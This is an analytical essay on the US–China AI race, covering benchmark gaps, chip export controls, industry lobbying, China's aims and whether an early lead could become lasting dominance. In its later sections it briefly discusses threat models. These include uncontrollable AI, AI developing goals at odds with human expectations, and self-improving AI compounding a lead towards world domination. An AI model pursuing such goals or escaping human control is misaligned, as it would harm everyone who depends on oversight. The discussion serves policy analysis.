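# The AI race between nations and the concentration of power

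## The rivals, the stakes and what concentrated power means

Governments, companies and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence as a race between countries, chiefly the United States and China, that one of them will win. This description is usually called race framing. Concentration of power means that fewer people or organizations can decide matters for others, and fewer can stop them. The two are linked because a country or company that pulled far ahead might gain that kind of control, and because the fear of losing can persuade people to accept it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, lists concentrated power among the harms AI could do to a society, and racing among the pressures that make every other harm more likely and worse.

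The United States and China have the strongest developers and the largest ambitions. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and wants American technology to dominate worldwide. China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030. The European Union wants its industries to use AI widely and to depend less on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia hope to turn energy and oil wealth into data centres that serve customers abroad, and India wants computing capacity at home and models that work in its own languages. The United States may leave such countries less room to pursue their own aims. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), citing Reuters, the White House was drafting plans in August 2026 to make other countries pick a side.

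Private companies do most of the work of building advanced AI. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and their nearest Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). All of them need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the parameters so that others can run and adapt the models. Most leading American developers do not publish the parameters of their best models.

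AI development might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, or to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either. US officials now also use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an official who talks about winning at it may only mean products like next year's chatbots.

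### Four contests under one word

A country can lead in one kind of AI competition, such as capability, and trail in another, such as adoption. The US government treats the two separately in its instructions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, the American standards agency. CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities of US and adversary systems and the adoption of foreign ones.

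The contest to build the most capable model gets most of the headlines. Public tests and leaderboards track it, and a new release can change the rankings within weeks.

Military use is harder to follow because armed forces keep their results secret. Since 2017, the US Defense Department has worked on software that picks out people and objects in drone video, under a programme called Project Maven. China's armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies. Tests of hacking skill are among the few public measures that clearly bear on military use. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The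 network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded target.

Adoption across the economy, which economists call diffusion, is how widely firms, public services and households use AI. A country could do well at this even if it bought or copied every model it used.

The remaining contest is over the supply of advanced chips, the machines that make them, memory, data centres and power. When a country's companies are among the few suppliers at one stage of production, its government can cut rivals off, usually through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, equipment or software to named countries or buyers. The United States is in a strong position. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford University figures reported by MeriTalk, though the number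 of data centres is only a rough guide to their computing power.

Confusing these contests has consequences for policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian criticizes a "but China" bundle, in which any Chinese strength is treated as evidence that the United States can't risk slowing down. In one of her examples, commentators infer that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and cheap electricity can't make up for Chinese companies' lack of advanced chips and memory. Her argument is about whether China would overtake the United States at the frontier if American companies slowed down. A minister who cares about factory output would reasonably give more weight to diffusion than she does.

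The word "race" also misleads by suggesting a finish line. In an arms race, each side builds because the other is building, and each tries to stay ahead with no set end. Britain and Germany spent heavily on competing battleship fleets from the late 1890s until the First World War ended the competition in 1914. The victors then began another naval race among themselves, which they halted for a time by treaty. Beliefs about the other side can drive such spending as much as facts do. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

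AI rankings have so far changed more like this than like a sprint. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI ranked higher. Some people do think AI has a finish line, because they expect whoever first builds AGI or superintelligence to keep the lead for good, and if they are right, the comparison to a sprint fits.

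### Who is ahead in late 2026

The United States had a clear lead in 2023. The website Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 and the best Chinese model less than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that by March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. France's Mistral, the highest-scoring European developer in the report's selection, had 1,416, just behind DeepSeek.

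Stanford HAI puts that American lead at 2.7% and considers the gap effectively closed. The percentage is not very informative, because this kind of rating scale has no natural zero. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. With the lead of 300 points or more in 2023, they would have preferred it at least 85% of the time. So the gap did shrink, at least in voters' preferences. But Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena scores by adapting to the platform, without a matching gain in general ability.

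The gap is larger on harder tests. In April 2026 the American testing body, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and the scores are chosen to best explain which models solved which tasks. On the scale CAISI reports, 200 extra points treble the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

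The measured gap between DeepSeek's model and American ones depended largely on the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. It tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but on an unpublished programming test built by CAISI, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which is a reason to trust the unpublished one more.

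CAISI is not neutral, since NIST describes it as a key part of its efforts to secure American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and Epoch AI, a research institute with no such mandate, reaches a similar conclusion. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

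More recent scores are mixed. At the start of October 2026, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, another set of tests, at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. Yet only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, the Artificial Analysis index had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap comes from a change in Artificial Analysis's method in the preceding weeks, which added tests that counted somewhat against the Chinese models. For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3,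 the best open-weight model, about half a year behind closed models. Overall, the gap is probably between four and nine months for demanding work and much smaller for ordinary conversation.

Countries rank differently on AI adoption. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 put the United Arab Emirates first, with well over half of working-age people using generative AI. Several European countries came ahead of the United States, which was twenty-fourth with about 28%, and China and India were lower still. Microsoft relies heavily on data from its own products, so its figure for China deserves some caution. China does install more industrial robots than any other country, as Fortune noted. Driverless taxis are in mass use in both China and the United States. Stanford HAI counted 11 million driverless rides by China's Apollo Go in 2025 and about 450,000 trips a week by America's Waymo,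 though the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Four levels at which power can concentrate

Grey and Segerie describe power as concentrating when fewer actors come to control AI capabilities. The number of actors matters, but so does whether anyone can overrule them. Two companies under strict courts and regulators may hold less power than ten companies under none. It also matters who is gaining power and at whose expense, which can differ from one level to the next.

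Power shifts between countries when one government can decide what people in another may build. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. Z.ai then delayed its planned releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Many of the data centres it could no longer rent from were in other Asian countries, so the American rules affected a Chinese company through third parties.

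Companies and states can also gain power over each other. When the British and American institutes ran their hacking tests in July 2026, they tested the closed American models without the safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the models' full capabilities. A government cannot by itself switch off the safeguards on a model that runs on a company's own servers, so the two governments needed the developers' cooperation to learn how capable the systems were. A government that depends on such cooperation is in a weak position to regulate.

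Within a government, people usually worry that the executive will take power from legislatures, courts and regional authorities. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order let the president act alone to pursue much of what the Senate had rejected, though it could not repeal any law and judges would still decide each case.

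How concentrated power is inside a company depends on who can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as its rules allowed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The staff's support for Altman had mattered more than the board's formal authority. The staff therefore held power too, and they would have had less of it in a company that needed fewer people.

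A company's accounts don't show how much power it has over its customers, because that depends on what alternatives they have. China's home market has more than 1,100 large language models, and a Bloomberg analyst cited by The Business Times thinks a price war may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. ByteDance's Doubao is ahead of its rivals at making money from a chatbot app, yet a user who dislikes its terms can switch to DeepSeek or Tencent free of charge. American developers face a milder version of the same problem. The top four on Arena in March 2026 were within 25 points of one another, so a customer who changed supplier would lose little. Sales begin to bring power when customers lose their alternatives, for instance because one company has bought up the scarce chips or a government has built its work around a single supplier's system.

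A company can influence the field without having much of either. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI (2026) judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep running it, whatever Z.ai later decides.

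## Where the race story came from and whom it serves

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017. In July of that year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that ranked the contest at least as high as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sam Altman of OpenAI privately told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Outsiders could read China's published plan, but they had no way to check Altman's claim about a secret project, which he made while asking for money.

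### How the meaning of winning changed

The race story became official advice in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI warned that the United States was unprepared for China's progress. Congress had set up the commission, which was chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Some members' companies sold to the Pentagon and could expect to gain from these recommendations.

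In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call the controls sweeping because they applied to American chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world. Earlier restrictions had named particular firms, but these targeted the computing power behind frontier AI, a change that *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats as decisive. ChatGPT came out a month later, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain the controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces them to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission and had earlier studied risks to humanity's survival at Oxford.

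After ChatGPT, three beliefs became popular among American policymakers: that AGI was coming soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. If all three are true, a lead of a few months is worth almost any sacrifice. But if AGI arrives gradually, a country a few months behind has time to catch up. In January 2025, two Axios reporters wrote that President Biden's senior officials had steered every background conversation back to China and had calculated every move to stop China from reaching AGI first.

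Two essays in 2024 urged the United States and its allies to scale up AI quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and that the free world's survival was at stake. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on compute and energy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" that allied countries scale up fast while denying their rivals key chips. Under his plan, authoritarian states could either liberalize and share the economic benefits or face a superior AI-equipped military. That November, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk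 of an AI Race*).

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day President Trump took office. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. In July the administration published its "Winning the Race" plan, and Trump told an audience that America had started the AI race and would win it (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025).

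But several of Trump's advisers did not think AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. These officials needed another definition of victory, and David Sacks offered one. He said the world should run on the American technology stack, meaning American chips, cloud services, models and software, rather than China's. The Wire China describes the same change, saying that the Biden administration reportedly wanted to beat China to AGI, while the Trump administration put more weight on keeping American technology in the lead worldwide.

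The new definition reversed the argument about chips. If winning means reaching AGI first, every advanced chip sold to China helps the rival. But the same sale helps the United States slightly if winning means that everyone uses American technology, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Nvidia, which designs the chips, took the second view and called export controls misguided. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, which angered many national security experts in Washington.

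Neither definition has replaced the other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, still argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on a new scale and shift the balance between nations. That summer, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were closing the gap by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Amid talk of a ban on open-weight models, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter against restrictions titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". More than 100 companies signed it, but Anthropic did not. An appeal to American leadership could therefore support arguments for or against restrictions. When Trump rejected calls to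 slow down in September, he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" without giving any definition.

### Who promoted the story

The most detailed study of the race story's promoters is *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the study, traces the race claim through newspaper advertisements, company white papers, congressional hearings, submissions to government and published essays. It compares those statements with the speakers' contracts, investments, donations and moves into government. The researchers' main finding is that technology companies and their backers used the story to advance a broad agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

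Different people promoted the race story at different times. Defence suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI used it to argue for military spending. Under Biden, the influential promoters were people who took AGI seriously, including Schmidt, Amodei and researchers at CSET and the RAND Corporation. Under Trump, influence passed to investors and companies with personal ties to the White House. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

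Evidence of this kind shows who made the claim, what they wanted and whom they knew, but it can't show that the claim changed an official's mind. A search that starts with companies may also miss politicians and generals who came to the same view on their own. A broader sample suggests that race talk is common well beyond the firms that profit from it. Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words on AI from politicians, civil servants, industry, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States in 2024. Four frames dominated: a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war, and a building project. In Stone's interpretation, industry chooses its frames deliberately and other speakers end up using them.

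Old prejudices may also have helped the story spread. A peer-reviewed article, *Yellow Techno-Peril*, connects American talk of an AI arms race to a long tradition of anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. If that is right, some of the story's appeal has little to do with AI or lobbying.

### How a claim about China becomes a policy gain

People who invoke the race usually start by saying that China is close behind and that losing would be a disaster. They then connect that danger to one decision, such as a testing rule or a budget line. They take the argument to officials through advertising, a formal submission or a personal contact, and the officials decide, perhaps for reasons of their own. The connection to one decision is often the weakest part, because even if China is close behind, a particular rule may not slow American companies enough to matter. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank,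 told Transformer it's an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

An early use of the race argument was against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Nothing in his explanation suggests that fear of China decided the matter.

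A year later the argument failed in the US Senate. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements about not letting China get the upper hand, and the head of a trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The House approved the ban, but the Senate voted almost unanimously against it. Schumer voted with the majority, though he had warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. So a senator could accept the race story and still doubt that state laws would make the US lose.

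OpenAI used the argument to support a wider range of requests. In March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the coming action plan, and Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI gave the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. On copyright, it argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever they could get, so American companies would fall behind if they needed permission. Loosening the limits would harm authors and publishers and would benefit OpenAI immediately, whether or not there was a race.

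The administration's plan that July promised faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, but it left out copyright. OpenAI's influence is hard to measure even where the plan matched its requests, because an administration opposed to regulation would probably have wanted much of this anyway.

Companies have used the same argument to seek military contracts. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that America must win the AI war. Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both companies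 also had products that the armed forces wanted, so the warnings explain at most part of their sales.

The best example of subsidies is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in which Congress set aside about $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. *U.S. Technological Containment* counts the act among Washington's responses to competition with China. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, finds that the race argument has also been used to resist laws on competition and privacy. It says the argument began as an occasional talking point and has become an established position shared by government, the military and industry.

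Companies have since put money into elections. In the United States, committees called super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future, which had raised more than $100 million by May 2026. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta has launched two of its own, one for AI policy in California and another for candidates in other states. A committee this large can affect how a legislator votes without spending anything, if the legislator expects it to back an opponent.

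Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements have urged Americans to protect their competitive edge against China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, used the race story against Sanders as well as his proposal, saying that lawmakers asking for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

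### The postponed executive order

In May 2026 Trump himself used the race argument to justify postponing an AI safety order that his own staff had prepared. He was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

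The draft was fairly mild. Developers would have voluntarily given the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release so that agencies could look for cybersecurity dangers, according to press reports summarized in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Officials had grown worried about these dangers after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. Trump did not say which parts of the draft he disliked, as Central News Agency's *川普延後簽署AI行政命令 美中競爭與監管取捨浮現* (2026) points out.

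The delay lasted less than two weeks. By 2 June Trump had signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). If press accounts of the draft are right, the longest review period fell by two-thirds. The order kept the review and left it voluntary. The companies may have got a shorter wait because of the race argument, but it did not overcome officials' fear of what the models could do.

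### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The title adapts the Cold War phrase "mutually assured destruction". If each government drops its safeguards because the other might, neither gains much advantage and both become less safe.

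Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks what else must be true for deregulation to be worth the sacrifice. The lead a country gains by deregulating must last, regulation must slow companies down substantially, and a faster, less regulated industry must leave the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

He doubts that leads last, citing a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Harder tests still show a gap of several months, but his broader point has support. According to an essay in Lawfare, a leader's advances often help its competitors catch up, because knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

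Much of the research on whether regulation slows companies concerns environmental rules, and one review that Abiri cites finds that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. Environmental rules are only a limited guide to AI rules, and we can infer little about badly designed rules from his claim that well-designed ones can help innovation. The June 2026 order offers a more direct test. A 30-day review delays each release by up to a month, but a company can keep training its next model during the review. The delay therefore doesn't accumulate, and a lead of about seven months would shrink by no more than one. A rule that halted training would reduce the lead far more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, so it can also absorb some delay.

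On safety, Abiri expects cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and in the long term AI systems that nobody can control. He argues that in each case weak oversight also helps a country's enemies, because they can obtain the same capabilities. Some American officials have considered this trade-off and chosen speed. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't reliably do what people intend.

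Abiri is persuasive about ordinary commercial leads, which have repeatedly shrunk, but less so against people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly as systems improve their successors. These people can agree that every lead so far has been temporary and still believe the next one could be permanent.

### What China's conduct suggests

Much of the race story depends on what China is trying to do. Its broadest national AI strategy, the AI Plus initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and public services. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent purpose is to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all spread across many countries and made them richer and stronger over decades.

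The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, comes a little closer to the American story. It says the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which less strongly suggests a machine that matches humans at everything. The wording commits the government to very little, but it shows that the subject is now part of the national plan.

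Companies' spending supports the same conclusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other areas, shaped by both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Transformer lists these areas as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

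But low spending may reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of ambition, because a company that can't buy chips will spend less on data centres. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates that Huawei would make AI computing capacity equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 top-grade chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all called limited access to chips their main constraint.

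How China uses the chips it has is a better indication of whether it is racing to AGI. A government set on reaching AGI first would have a strong reason to pool its chips for one large training project. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. A shortage of chips can't explain that, because the fewer a country has, the more it would gain by pooling them.

Chinese laboratories' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, where leading researchers discussed how to catch up with the United States. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said China might not have enough people willing to take very risky bets on new methods, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Several prominent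 Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

Xi Jinping speaks publicly about shared dangers and benefits. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, he asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to keep them safe when algorithms take part in decisions, as quoted in Guangming Daily's *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026). China used the conference to launch a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. China also opposes using national security as a blanket reason to refuse cooperation, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). The same state magazine criticized race talk directly in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026).

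These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. The leaders were speaking to foreigners, and Beijing benefits from rejecting the race story, much as some American companies benefit from promoting it. If other governments decided there was no race, they would have less reason to deny China advanced chips.

A November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, is harder to dismiss because the party writes the journal largely for its own members. The article warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on such a danger in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence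 explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and the article does not call for slowing down. It may express the journal's view without signaling a change of policy.

The *Qiushi* article weakens the claim that Chinese officials see AI only as a kind of electricity. Leaders who think an intelligence explosion is possible might fear that the Americans will get there first, or fear the explosion itself, and the article dwells on the second. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are talking more openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

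The evidence fits a Chinese government that wants to be strong in AI, mainly for economic reasons, and has so far left the pursuit of AGI to companies. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### Interested parties can be right

People who profit from a warning may still be correct. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Someone who sincerely expected AGI within a few years would make the same investments, so the fund is little evidence either way about his forecast. The industry's interests also conflict, as when Anthropic supports chip controls that cost Nvidia sales.

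Some writers who question parts of the race story accept that the rivalry exists. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition real and the risks genuine, but doubts that there is a single finish line that brings permanent advantage. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two poorly controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The strongest critics recognize only the race among companies. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a race for global dominance a fiction and describes the actual AGI race as mainly between American companies. The same work also cites reports that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests that the Chinese government does not see AI as an ordinary industry.

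The critics have backers too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Lu is a resident journalist, as Transformer discloses. It has also funded CSET and RAND, which both helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation has therefore paid for work on both sides of the argument. Abiri teaches at Peking University. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge University project that published a collection of essays against the arms-race framing in June 2026, used to be head of policy at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. These connections are good reasons to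 check the critics' evidence, just as one should check the advocates', but they are not evidence about China.

Several of the Cambridge essayists warn that framing AI as a race could make it one, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Samm Sacks saw a small example in Shanghai in July 2025, when the US released its action plan during a conference there. The plan's first line describes a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

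China's intentions could also change for reasons of its own, such as a better supply of chips or a breakthrough at one of its laboratories. The clearest sign of a state drive for AGI would be the central government starting to gather compute into a single project. American officials might not notice this at once because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

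## Would being first bring lasting dominance?

How much risk is worth taking to win an AI race depends on what the winner gets. The prize might be only a few years of higher sales and a better-equipped army, which rivals could tolerate losing. But many advocates of racing think the first country to reach AGI or superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term strictly in 2014, as advantages sufficient for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses his definition.

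Officials seldom explain how a lead would turn into dominance. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning looks like or what their investments will bring. Researchers have described three routes. AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into an enormous one, new weapons could neutralize rivals' nuclear forces, or the leader's economy could outgrow everyone else's. The military and economic routes also rely on self-improving AI, because a country only seven months ahead has little time to build an arsenal or an industrial base before others catch up.

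### How self-improving AI could widen a lead

The supply of good researchers limits how fast a developer can improve its AI. If AI systems could do all of the research, from choosing experiments to judging the results, a developer could run thousands of copies and have them design a better successor, which would then do the research even faster. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this "intelligence recursion" and distinguishes it from AI that merely helps human researchers.

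If better AI speeds up AI research, a lead that stays the same in months can grow in capability. In a made-up example, suppose AI capability doubles once a year and a rival follows the same path seven months behind. The leader is then always about 1.5 times as capable as the rival. Now suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, because better AI does better research. After about four and a half years, the leader has doubled its capability ten times and the rival fewer than seven, so the leader is roughly ten times as capable, even though the rival is still only seven months behind.

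If each doubling takes longer than the last, the lead is worth less every year. That could happen if good ideas become harder to find, or if experiments need chips and time that extra researchers can't replace. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half forecast at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks, though no one has observed such a speedup.

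The public evidence from 2026 shows AI speeding up AI research, but not yet sustaining it without people. Rendall and colleagues say only that the early stages are arguably visible, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. One study they cite, PostTrainBench, tests whether agents can do post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In results published in March 2026, the agents improved the models they were given, but their versions generally fell well short of those made by the developers' own teams. Newer agents may do better, though post-training is only one part of AI development.

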